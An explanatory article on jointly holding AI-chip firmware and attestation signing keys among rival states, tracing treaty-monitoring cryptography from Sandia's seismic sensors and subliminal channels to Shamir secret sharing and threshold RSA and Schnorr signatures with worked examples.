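# Shared custody of firmware and attestation signing keys among rival states

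## What signing and attestation keys control in a chip

Shared custody of signing keys means that several parties who do not trust one another jointly hold a computer chip's cryptographic keys. Some of these keys control which firmware the chip will run. Firmware is the low-level program that controls the chip and starts before any other software. Other keys are used for attestation, in which the chip proves to someone far away what it is and which firmware it is running. Today the company that designs the chip, the vendor, normally holds both kinds of key. That suits customers who trust the vendor, but it works much less well for two rival states that want to use the same chips to check on each other, for example to confirm that neither is training an AI model above an agreed size.

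*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an agreement is difficult to police because an inspector whom every major power trusts with its secrets is extremely hard to find. It proposes having the chip do the inspector's work. This is credible only if neither side, and no company answerable to one side, controls the keys alone.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

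A key pair consists of two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Today's computers cannot work out the private key from the public key in any practical amount of time.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. To sign a file, the owner computes its hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key.

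A valid signature proves only that someone in control of the private key signed that exact file. It does not prove that the file is harmless or that the key's owner signed it willingly. A certificate is a signed file in which the holder of one key vouches that another public key belongs to a particular person or machine. Certificates form chains, and each chain ends in a root key that the checker accepts without further proof.

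### One chip from power-on to attestation

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for AI work, is a convenient example. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the chip's internals. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieced together much of the rest by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. Some details remain uncertain, such as which of two security processors produces the attestation.

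When the GPU powers on, a small security processor inside it runs start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. All later checks depend on this code, which is called the chip's root of trust. It loads the security processor's own firmware and checks its signature. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller outside the GPU also checks this firmware. The driver on the host computer then sends firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU, along with hashes, signatures and public keys. Because the public keys arrive with the firmware they are used to verify, they prove nothing unless they match something already fixed in the chip. The security processor verifies and starts the first piece of this firmware, which then verifies the next.

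The whole procedure is called secure boot. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware locks then prevent changes to the firmware until the next reset.

A firmware signature normally stays valid indefinitely, so an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known security hole and exploit it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware with a lower number. Nertney and Mandakolathur count rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA's protected mode must withstand. Rollback protection also creates a risk for anyone sharing custody of the keys, because a bad update that raises the stored number shuts out the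 good versions before it.

Once its firmware is running, the chip can attest. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key, different for every chip, into fuses on the silicon. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with hashes of firmware it has loaded to derive a second key, so different firmware yields a different key. The GPU signs its attestation report with this second key. Gu and colleagues found that the report has room for 64 records, each with the hash of one component, and includes a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

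The verifier, a program that may run far from the chip, first collects a chain of five certificates. The chip's fused key signs the lowest certificate, which certifies the key that signs reports. An NVIDIA provisioning authority certifies the fused key, and the remaining two certificates are one for the chip model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root with its own stored copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Then it requests the report, checks the signature, and compares the hashes with a list of expected values that it downloads from a second NVIDIA service. The chip fails if any hash doesn't match. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same dependence in NVIDIA's next generation, where the GPU releases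 the keys for a protected session only after the chain validates.

A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA has little to rely on when checking an attestation, because the company supplies the root of trust, the revocation status and the expected values.

Other vendors build their chips similarly. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for Huawei's AI chips, relies on a key that the vendor embeds during manufacture and on a start-up check for the manufacturer's signature. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes unchangeable start-up code that authenticates the next stage with Graphcore's firmware signing key. A state that replaces American chips with Chinese ones only changes which company its rivals have to trust.

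### What a sole holder could do with each key

A chip runs new firmware only if it has been signed with the firmware signing key, which is a private key. If a treaty required chips to count the computations they perform, the sole holder of this key could sign a version that reports half the true count, and secure boot would accept it on every chip of that model. Attestation offers some protection, because the report would include the new firmware's hash, which a verifier would not recognise. That protection fails if the key holder also controls the list of expected values, as NVIDIA does. NVIDIA presents attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, and firmware that NVIDIA wrote to deceive would meet that description.

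The endorsement key certifies that a device key belongs to a genuine chip. In practice it is a small hierarchy of keys. For one of its network switches, NVIDIA documents a root authority, an intermediate authority kept at its headquarters, and further authorities for the manufacturing facilities, which certify individual devices. Someone with an endorsement key could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and use the laptop to sign any report. The report would pass every check because the certificates would be real, even though no chip was involved. A state with such a key could show inspectors compliant reports from chips that don't exist while its real chips did something else.

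The device key is the private key inside one particular chip that signs its attestations. (The H100 divides this role between the fused key and the key it derives at start-up, both unique to that chip.) Someone who extracts it can forge attestations from that chip, but no other, until the vendor revokes the certificate. Petrie and Aarne therefore require their design to prevent anyone from falsifying a chip's claims with a stolen key. Extraction may require opening the package and probing the silicon. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from the threats it defends against, and Gu and colleagues note that they carry a high chance of destroying the chip. That risk would be less of a deterrent to a government with a hundred thousand GPUs than to a thief with one.

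A device key is useful only inside its chip, so states cannot hold it jointly. They can share the firmware signing key and the endorsement key, but certifying each new device key at the factory raises separate difficulties.

### Reaching a vendor's key by law or by theft

Even a vendor that protects its signing key from theft may have to use it as a government directs. The best-documented attempt to compel such use is the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), issued that February. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone used by Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, but did not have the passcode. The court ordered Apple to disable the function that might erase the phone after wrong guesses, let agents submit passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the software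 added between attempts. It suggested that Apple do this with a "signed iPhone Software file" that would run in temporary memory and only on that phone. The court relied on the All Writs Act, a very old statute that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction.

The FBI needed Apple's help because, as the US government (2016) told the court in its brief of 10 March, Apple's devices will not run software without Apple's electronic signature. The brief called Apple's code and signature "the keys to the kingdom". A footnote said the government had not demanded the source code and private signature because it thought Apple would find that less palatable, but that handing them over might be an alternative if Apple preferred it. The footnote cited an appeals court that had upheld sanctions against a company for defying an order which included surrendering a private encryption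 key.

Apple (2016) replied on 15 March that the All Writs Act gave the court no such power, that Congress had declined to grant it, and that the order would violate the First Amendment and the right to due process. The technical dispute matters more for shared custody. The government argued that the software could not endanger other phones, because anyone who changed the phone's identifier in it would invalidate the signature. Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander answered that Apple could probably adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes. Both can be right, because the signature stops outsiders from changing the file but not the key holder or a court that can command the holder.

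No court settled whether the government could compel Apple's signature. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later, prosecutors announced that they had the data and no longer needed Apple (US Department of Justice, *Government's Status Report*, 2016), and Judge Sheri Pym vacated the order on 29 March (Choi, 2017). A US attorney told the press that the outside help was the only reason for stopping, DW reported. A federal judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drug case (JURIST, *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone*, 2016). The episode still shows that a government will try to compel a signature over a single phone, and a rival state would have to assume that it might try harder over the chips that verify an arms agreement. Apple could fight in public,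 but a vendor under a secret order, or in a country without independent courts, might not be able to.

Theft is the second route. In April 2023 a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and released an archive in which the security firm Binarly (2025) counted 27 keys for signing firmware images. The archive also held four private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's start-up check, and these keys affected 116 MSI devices. *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen* (Schneier, 2023) reports a researcher's warning that MSI lacked the automated patching of larger manufacturers and so could not revoke keys as they could. An attacker with the keys would still have to get a malicious update onto the machines, which is hard, but the signature check would no longer block it.

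### Four parties and two aims

Any scheme for sharing these keys has to deal with at least four parties. The state hosting the chips has physical possession of them and plenty of time to open them. It wants the chips to keep working and not be used to spy on it. Its rivals see only the attestations and want them to be true. The vendor designed the chip and holds the keys today. The vendor's government can pressure the vendor and will often be one of the rivals, so a prudent designer would count the vendor and its government as a single party.

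The first aim of shared custody is that no party can sign alone, since a lone signer could approve firmware that gives false reports or vouch for chips that don't exist. The second is that no party can block a signature alone by refusing to take part. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* of the *n* holders can produce a signature together. Threshold signatures are one way to enforce this without ever assembling the key. Blocking a signature takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders, so the two aims conflict, because each extra holder required for signing reduces the number needed to block by one. A 3-of-5 rule takes three holders to sign and three to block, while a 4-of-5 rule takes four to sign and two to block.

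When two rivals hold one share each, either can sign alone if the signing threshold *k* is 1, and either can block alone if *k* is 2, so no threshold prevents both. Allies make the problem harder because they can combine their shares. To prevent a bloc with *m* of the *n* shares from signing alone, *m* must be at most *k* − 1. To prevent it from blocking alone, *m* must be at most *n* − *k*. Adding these limits gives 2*m* ≤ *n* − 1, so every bloc must hold fewer than half the shares. Two blocs can both meet this condition only if an outsider holds the remaining shares, and that outsider then has the deciding vote in every dispute between them.

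The effect of refusing to sign an update depends on what the chips do without one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or stop working. A blocking group could then shut down a country's AI computing within about three months. Without that rule, the chips would keep running with any security holes in the old firmware, and the rivals would lose a means of pressure they may have counted on. Petrie and Aarne would allow different kinds of update to need different approvers, so that an urgent repair could pass with fewer signatures than a change to the rules, though someone would still have to verify that the repair changed nothing else.

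## Treaty sensors of the 1970s and 1980s that rival states could both trust

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, began designing a sensor that the United States and the Soviet Union could both trust. The sensor was for a proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests. Small underground explosions are hard to detect from abroad, so each country would have had to accept the other's seismometers on its own soil. In the technical literature, the host is the country where a sensor sits, and the monitor is the country that relies on its readings.

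The host wanted to read everything the device sent out of its territory, in case it was sending more than seismic data. The monitor wanted proof that nobody had altered the readings. Adleman and Rivest (1978) pointed out in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* that without such proof, the host could send a false record of quiet ground while testing a bomb.

*A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (Simmons, 1988) gives the fullest account of what followed. Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, thought treaty monitoring was the first application that needed authentication without secrecy. In American military practice, a sender authenticated a message by adding a secret suffix, then encrypted everything so that an enemy couldn't see the suffix and attach it to a false order. But no host state would accept a sealed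 sensor on its soil that broadcast in a code it couldn't read.

### From a secret key to a public one

In 1972 the only ciphers available used one secret key for both encryption and decryption. Simmons and his colleagues Stewart and Stokes used such a cipher to compute a short authenticator, now called a message authentication code, from the seismic data. The device encrypted the data block by block, feeding each result into the next step, so the final value depended on the key and every bit of the data. It then sent the data unencrypted with the authenticator attached.

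The host could read the data at once, but the authenticator looked like random digits and might have concealed a message. The monitor therefore had to hand over the key afterwards so that the host could recompute the authenticator and check that it matched. Simmons noticed that both sides were relying on the same hard problem, finding a key that turns given data into a given authenticator. The host would have had to solve it for data and authenticators it had already seen in order to forge a reading, while the monitor would have had to solve it for innocent data and an authenticator of its choosing in order to hide a message.

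The weakness of this arrangement was that the host had to wait for each key. In the version Adleman and Rivest describe, the United States would have surrendered each key at the end of the month. They report that the people involved found a month too long but thought more frequent handovers would make the keys too risky to manage. Simmons describes a way to shorten the wait, in which the cipher itself generated a long series of keys and the monitor released each one after roughly the time a signal takes to travel to a satellite link and back. The host still had to trust the monitor until it released each key.

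Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, removed the wait. The United States would put a private key in the borehole with the seismometer, in a memory that erased itself if anyone tampered with the package, and would give the Soviet Union the public key. The device would use the private key to encrypt each reading along with the station's identity, the date, the time and a message number. Anyone with the public key could decrypt the message. If it contained the expected details, it was genuine, because nobody without the private key could have produced a cipher that decrypted to them. Soviet technicians could hold each transmission briefly and read it before letting it leave the country.

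The volume of data also favoured this approach. Ross Anderson's chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) puts it at about 10<sup>8</sup> bits a day, or nearly 1,200 bits a second. One-time authentication tags would have resisted an opponent with unlimited computing power, but they need new secret key material for every message. The designers chose RSA, a public-key method that can reuse the same key pair and whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

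### Signatures that a government could not disown

The public-key design would convince the monitor that a reading was genuine. According to Simmons, that was enough if the monitor meant to respond alone, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium. But it was not enough to persuade the United Nations or an ally, because the United States had installed the private key and could have kept a copy. Moscow could dismiss an incriminating record as an American forgery, and Washington could not have proved otherwise.

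A government could also disown a signature made with its own key by claiming that the responsible official had defected with the key. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers' solution was to generate the keys inside the seismic package after both sides had sealed it. No official would ever have seen the private key, so a defector could not have stolen it.

Both governments then had to trust the package. If one side built it, the other would suspect hidden functions, such as a way to leak the new key. Several proposals therefore had the builder deliver a batch of devices and let the other side choose some to dismantle. Suppose the builder delivers ten, and the inspectors take nine apart at random and install the last. Provided the inspectors can recognise a rigged device when they open it, a builder who rigs one device escapes detection one time in ten, and a builder who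 rigs more than one is always caught.

Another idea was to let all the parties contribute to a single key. Simmons describes schemes in which the host, the monitor and an arbiter (an outside party able to certify disputed messages) each supplied a random number. The device would combine the three using exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Someone who knew two of the numbers would still know nothing about the combined key. This is the simplest form of secret sharing, in which every holder has to take part.

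The logic was sound, but Sandia gave the idea up because of what Simmons calls practical difficulties with trust in equipment. He does not spell them out, but one clear difficulty is that whoever built the machine that combines the three numbers and uses the result could make it keep a copy. The same problem arises whenever several states contribute to a firmware signing key that then exists whole inside one party's hardware.

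### Authentication channels in series

Sandia's final design kept the keys apart and gave each party its own machine. Each would build its own authentication equipment, load it with a private key that nobody else knew, and share the matching public key with everyone. The machines worked in series, so that each encrypted what the one before it had produced. If *m* is a seismic reading and *H*, *M* and *A* stand for encryption by the host's, monitor's and arbiter's machines, the station might transmit

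*c* = *A*(*M*(*H*(*m*))).

Anyone could use the public keys to undo the three layers, outermost first, and read *m*, but a forger would need all three private keys. Each party could use the cipher and key length it trusted most without the others having to agree, and a weakness in one machine would leave the other layers intact.

The design also dealt with disavowal, in which the host published its own private key to cast doubt on an embarrassing record. The monitor could then imitate the host's machine as well as its own, but not the arbiter's, so the record would remain good evidence. If every other party conspired against the monitor, it could still use its own layer to tell which readings were genuine, but it could no longer convince outsiders. Simmons considered this worst case improbable and observed that it was no worse than the monitor's position from the start under the earlier public-key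 design.

Simmons presented the result to a general engineering audience in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). Each participant needed to trust only the part it had contributed, none had to accept any secrecy in the data, and only collusion among all of them could produce an undetectable forgery. He wrote that nearly two decades of development had produced a complete technical solution.

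Channels in series are equivalent to a *k*-of-*n* rule with *k* equal to *n*, so any one party can stop the output by switching off its machine. This is tolerable for a seismic station because the host could always have cut the cable, and the monitor learns something if the station goes silent at a suspicious moment. The same rule would be much harder to accept for chip firmware, where one refusal could delay an urgent repair.

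The claim of completeness also rested on an assumption. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* openly assumes that a sound data acquisition system already exists and that cheating can occur only through forging, changing or resending its data. Sandia had physical reasons to trust the seismometers. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how technicians would fit them in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would then probably detect any attempt to dig them out. Random inspections added protection.

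Even a seismometer that no one had tampered with could miss a test. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) warns that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a cavity or in porous rock, and that detecting this would take a dense network of stations inside the country. Three layers of encryption would have authenticated a misleading record as readily as an accurate one. Similarly, signatures from several states on a chip's firmware would not show whether the circuit that counts computations counts them all.

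Some later designs required both parties to trust the same machine instead of giving each its own. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed for monitoring nuclear warheads. It checks that data come from authentic equipment, signs them and passes them to the host, who again reviews them before forwarding them to the monitor.

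### A thousand silos and ten hidden bits

The search for messages that a host could safely let out of the country led Simmons to a different problem, in the signatures themselves. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) begins the story in 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed messages with signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge.

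*Nuclear Command and Control* adds that trucks would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so an attacker who didn't know where the missiles were would have to strike every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit indicating whether a missile was present, and an American facility would pass the message to Moscow. The United States was now the host, and its main worry was that a sensor might reveal its own location. Ten bits can take 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 values, enough to give every silo its own number. Sensors that hid ten extra bits in their replies could therefore identify the loaded silos, and a Soviet first strike would need to hit only 100 targets.

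The treaty details of this story are disputed. SALT II, the arms agreement the two countries signed in 1979, did not cut the American force to 100 Minuteman missiles, and the plan may have concerned the MX, a newer missile. The cryptography is also uncertain. According to *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, an early treaty design could have leaked a sensor's location through a scheme based on discrete logarithms, the problem of finding an exponent given the base and the result. But Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an earlier example based on factoring and treats the best-known discrete-logarithm signature as a recent invention. The United States never adopted the shuffling plan, but the weakness Simmons found is real whichever missile was involved.

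He named it the subliminal channel, a way to hide information inside a valid signature. His simplest example uses a cipher with two private keys, where the same public key decrypts messages encrypted with either one. The sensor sends a hidden bit by choosing which private key to use, one for 0 and the other for 1. The host decrypts the transmission and finds only the agreed message. The intended recipient, who knows both private keys, encrypts that message with each and sees which result matches the transmission.

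Many signature schemes offer far more choice than that, because the signer has to pick a new random number for every signature. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard, the public values are two primes *p* and *q*, where *q* divides *p* − 1, and a number *g* whose powers repeat after *q* steps. To sign a message with hash *h*, the holder of the private key *x* picks a random number *k* and computes

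*r* = (*g*<sup>*k*</sup> mod *p*) mod *q*

*s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k* mod *q*.

The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. Each choice of *k* gives a different pair, and all of them pass verification.

A sensor could be programmed to hide ten bits at positions agreed with Moscow in advance, say 72 to 81 of *r*. It would try different values of *k* until *r* had the right bits in those positions, which takes about a thousand attempts. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts, but the sensor can spread a longer message over many signatures. Anderson and colleagues note that a few bits per message could reveal a silo's location over time, and that a device could leak cryptographic keys in the same way. At ten bits per signature, a 256-bit private key would leak in 26 signatures.

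If the recipient already knows the private key, the sender can hide much more. The recipient can rearrange the second equation to get *k* = (*h* + *xr*)/*s* mod *q*, so the sender can use the secret message as *k*. Simmons reports that the capacity of such channels grew from a couple of bits at first to potentially a couple of hundred. A recipient with the private key can also forge signatures, but in the silo field that might not have mattered to Moscow, since it was both building the sensor and reading the replies.

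Cryptographers later disagreed about whether DSA was unusually prone to carrying hidden messages. Simmons's *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994) presented it as a convenient carrier. Anderson and colleagues concluded that its design minimises hidden capacity, because it closes a channel found in the older ElGamal signature, on which it builds. ElGamal usually works in a group whose size has many small factors, and anyone can, with modest effort, work out the remainder of *k* after division by those factors. A sender can therefore place a message in the remainder while giving away only an equal number of bits of its private key. DSA works in a group of prime size, so it has no such remainder to use. The difference would hardly have mattered for the silos, because the method of repeated attempts works in both schemes and ten bits were enough.

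The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a completely deterministic scheme such as basic RSA. With a properly made key and a fixed way of preparing the message, exactly one number passes verification, so the signer has nothing to choose. Generating DSA's *k* from the message by a fixed rule gives weaker assurance, because an inspector without the private key cannot tell from the signature whether the device followed the rule. RSA closes only the channel in the signature. A device that controls the timing or wording of its messages can still hide bits there, so the host also needs a strict format.

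The same concern applies to AI chips. A state that lets attestations leave its data centres would want to know that the random part of each signature does not contain a fragment of its model or of a key.

### How test-ban stations sign their data

The equipment Sandia National Laboratories had ready in the 1980s was much simpler than three machines in series. In the late 1970s the laboratory built the National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory for use inside another country, in less than 18 months. According to Sandia, the station sent seismic data unencrypted in one-second blocks, each with an authentication word computed from the data and a key word stored in the device. This method resembles the 1972 scheme more than its public-key successors. The authenticator was in the borehole beside the seismometers, behind a shield that prevented anyone from probing it for keys. It held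 enough key words for several years, switched between them automatically and destroyed them if anyone tried to pull the equipment out.

In 1996 governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with a worldwide network of stations called the International Monitoring System. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication at every critical station. Many countries would rely on the same data, and a shared secret key would have let any of them forge readings. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) described a trial on equipment that samples the air for radioactive particles. The station signed its data, and a data centre sent it authenticated commands, including one to replace its key pair and return the new public key.

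Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the arrangement at that time. Each station signs its data with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve version of DSA. Like DSA, standard ECDSA requires a new random number for every signature. A security token at the station generates the key pair, much as the sealed seismic package was meant to. The station's public key then goes to a certificate authority through a secure portal run by the Provisional Technical Secretariat, the treaty organisation's permanent staff in Vienna. The International Data Centre and member states' national data centres download the certificates and check the signature on each block of data. The International Data Centre does not use data that fail this check to detect events.

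Every member state can verify the signatures, but the secretariat has most of the control over the keys. It authorises the main commands to stations, including those for key management. Anyone who took over the certificate authority could certify their own key as a station's, just as the holder of a chip vendor's endorsement key could pass off a laptop as a genuine chip. Simmons had designed channels in series for governments that shared no trusted third party, but the test-ban states created an international body to fill that role. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) listed the International Data Centre as a potential single point of failure.

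The network also has a defence that does not depend on keys. According to Sandia National Laboratories, analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the system and watch for sudden changes in the station's background noise. A forger with a stolen or falsely certified key would therefore have to invent a record that matched other stations' measurements of the same event. Inspectors would find it much harder to get a second measurement of what a particular AI chip had computed.

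## Splitting a key and signing without reassembling it, 1979 to 2001

Sandia's idea of combining three secret numbers into one key had two drawbacks. Losing any one number destroyed the key, and whoever built the machine that combined them could make it keep a copy of the key. Cryptographers dealt with the first drawback in 1979. The second took about ten more years because it required signing with a key that never exists in one place.

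### Any *k* of *n* holders

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) divides a secret number into *n* shares so that any *k* of them reveal it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method uses arithmetic to replace the locks in a textbook puzzle, in which eleven scientists want to keep their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and each of the other six scientists must carry that key. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys.

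The method works because two points determine a straight line. For a 2-of-*n* rule, a dealer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret, and gives each holder one point on it. Any two holders can redraw the line and find the secret where it crosses the axis. One holder can't find it alone, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height. For a larger *k*, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine.

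Computers do this with whole numbers and remainders. Take 7 as the secret, and let "mod 11" mean that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The dealer picks the slope 3 at random, which gives the line

*f*(*z*) = 7 + 3*z* mod 11.

The secret is *f*(0). Holder 1 receives *f*(1) = 10, holder 2 receives *f*(2) = 13 − 11 = 2, and holder 3 receives *f*(3) = 16 − 11 = 5. Holder 2 cannot rule out any value of the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 7 fits with slope 3, and a secret of 0 fits with slope 1. Unlimited computing power would not help, which is unusual in cryptography.

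To recover the secret, the holders multiply their shares by numbers called Lagrange weights and add the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part. For holders 1 and 3, they are 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 has remainder 1, so the weights become 7 and 5. The sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which has remainder 7 when divided by 11, so the secret is 7.

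George Blakley published a geometric method in the same year. For a 3-of-*n* rule, the secret is a point in space and each holder gets a plane that passes through it. In the general case, *k* such surfaces in *k*-dimensional space meet at a single point (Block, 2026, in the lecture *Advanced Crypto*). Shamir thought Blakley's version somewhat less efficient, and most later work uses polynomials.

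According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, nuclear weapons helped to inspire secret sharing. From the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet strike might kill the country's leaders and leave an arsenal that nobody could arm. They wanted certain combinations of officers to be able to arm weapons. The chapter's hypothetical example is a British rule under which, if the prime minister had been assassinated, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. A dealer can set this up by marking the arming code as a point on an axis, drawing a line through it, and drawing a plane through the line. Each minister gets a point on the line and each general a point on the plane.

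A treaty might need a different rule, such as consent from each of two blocs. The dealer could first split the key into two numbers that add up to it, as banks do with the keys for cash machines. Shamir's method would then divide one number among the members of the first bloc and the other among the members of the second.

### The moment of reassembly

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. A signing device reads any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir pointed out that the device holds no secret between uses, so it needs no protection against inspection.

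During use, however, the device holds the whole key. The executives can watch it sign a cheque, but they can't see whether it erased the key afterwards. A company might reasonably trust its own machine, but among rival states, a single use of a dishonest machine would make the split worthless for as long as chips accept the key. Desmedt and Frankel (1991), in *Shared generation of authenticators and signatures*, rejected plain key sharing for signatures because "once used the key is revealed." They proposed that the holders compute the signature itself in pieces, which became known as a threshold signature.

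### Joint signatures with RSA

RSA lends itself to this because exponents add up when numbers are multiplied. If *h* is the hash of a file, its RSA signature is

*y* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*,

where *d* is the private key and *N* is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can check it by raising *y* to the public exponent *e*, which should give *h* again. Now suppose that *d* = *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> and that each holder knows one of the two parts. One holder computes *h* to the power *d*<sub>1</sub>, the other computes *h* to the power *d*<sub>2</sub>, and the product of the results is *y*. Neither has learned the other's part. The person who multiplies the results, called the combiner, learns only the signature and needs no special trust.

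A *k*-of-*n* rule is harder because the Lagrange weights contain fractions. To divide in the exponent, a holder would have to know a number derived from the two secret primes, and anyone who knew that number could work out the whole private key. Desmedt and Frankel had the dealer do the divisions when handing out the shares, so the holders could sign without exchanging messages with one another. But Desmedt and Frankel did not prove the scheme secure, and they assumed that no holder would try to spoil the signature.

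*Practical Threshold Signatures* (Shoup, 2000) removed both limitations. To clear the fractions, Shoup multiplied every weight by *n*! (the product of all whole numbers up to *n*), which always cancels the denominators. With three holders, *n*! is 6, and the weights 3/2 and −1/2 become 9 and −3. The combined result is then a known power of the signature, and the combiner can extract the signature with a standard calculation if *e* is a prime larger than *n*. The usual *e*, 65,537, is a prime larger than any plausible number of states.

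The result is an ordinary RSA signature, so a chip that already checks RSA signatures would need no modification to accept it. The signature also keeps basic RSA's protection against subliminal channels.

Shoup also made each holder prove that its contribution was correct. Otherwise, a state could block an update while appearing to cooperate, by sending a random number as its partial signature. The dealer publishes a number *v* and, for each holder *i*, the value *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is *v* raised to that holder's share *d*<sub>*i*</sub>. The holder must show, without revealing the share, that its partial signature uses the same exponent as *v*<sub>*i*</sub>. It picks a random number *r* and raises both *v* and a number computed from the file's hash to the power *r*. It then hashes all the values involved to get a challenge *c*, and publishes *c* with the answer *cd*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r*,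 in which *r* hides the share. To cheat, a holder would need to know the challenge before fixing the values that determine it, which the hash prevents. The combiner can therefore discard a bad contribution, identify who sent it, and use another holder's.

### A Schnorr signature by two of three holders

Schnorr signatures are related to DSA but use a simpler equation. They are easier to share among key holders because DSA requires the signer to divide by a secret random number. In *Provably Secure Distributed Schnorr Signatures and a (t, n) Threshold Scheme*, Stinson and Strobl (2001) proved the security of a *k*-of-*n* version that also withstands holders who misbehave.

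The public values *p*, *q* and *g* are of the same kind as in DSA. The private key is *x* and the public key is *Y* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *p*. To sign, the owner picks a fresh random number *r*, called a nonce, and computes *R* = *g*<sup>*r*</sup> mod *p*. Hashing *R* together with the message gives the challenge *c*. The signature consists of *R* and

*s* = *r* + *cx* mod *q*,

and a verifier checks that *g*<sup>*s*</sup> = *RY*<sup>*c*</sup> mod *p*. The equation for *s* contains only additions and a multiplication by a public number, so holders can each compute a part and add the parts up.

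Let *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 2, and use the secret 7 and the shares 10, 2 and 5 from before. The public key is 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 is divided by 23. Holders 1 and 3 want to sign a file, and holder 2 is absent.

1. Holder 1 picks the nonce 4 and announces 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. Holder 3 picks the nonce 9 and announces 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, which leaves 6.
2. They multiply the announced values. 16 × 6 = 96, which leaves *R* = 4.
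3. They hash *R* with the file. Suppose the challenge is *c* = 5.
4. Each holder adds its nonce to the product of the challenge, its Lagrange weight and its share. Holder 1 gets 4 + 5 × 7 × 10 = 354, which leaves 2 mod 11. Holder 3 gets 9 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 134, which also leaves 2.
5. The combiner adds the two partial signatures and gets *s* = 4.

The chip has only the public key 13, the file and the signature (4, 4). It checks that 2<sup>4</sup> equals 4 × 13<sup>5</sup> mod 23. The first value is 16. Since 13<sup>5</sup> is 4 mod 23, the second is 4 × 4 = 16 as well, so the chip accepts the file without the number 7 having appeared in any step.

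Checking a partial signature is just as easy. If 2 raised to each share is public, holder 1's public value is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, or 12 mod 23. Holder 1's challenge times its weight is 5 × 7 = 35, or 2 mod 11. The combiner checks that 2<sup>2</sup> and 16 × 12<sup>2</sup> are equal mod 23. They are, since the first is 4 and the second is 2,304, which leaves a remainder of 4.

With numbers this small, anyone could try all 11 possible private keys by hand. In real systems *q* typically has more than 70 digits.

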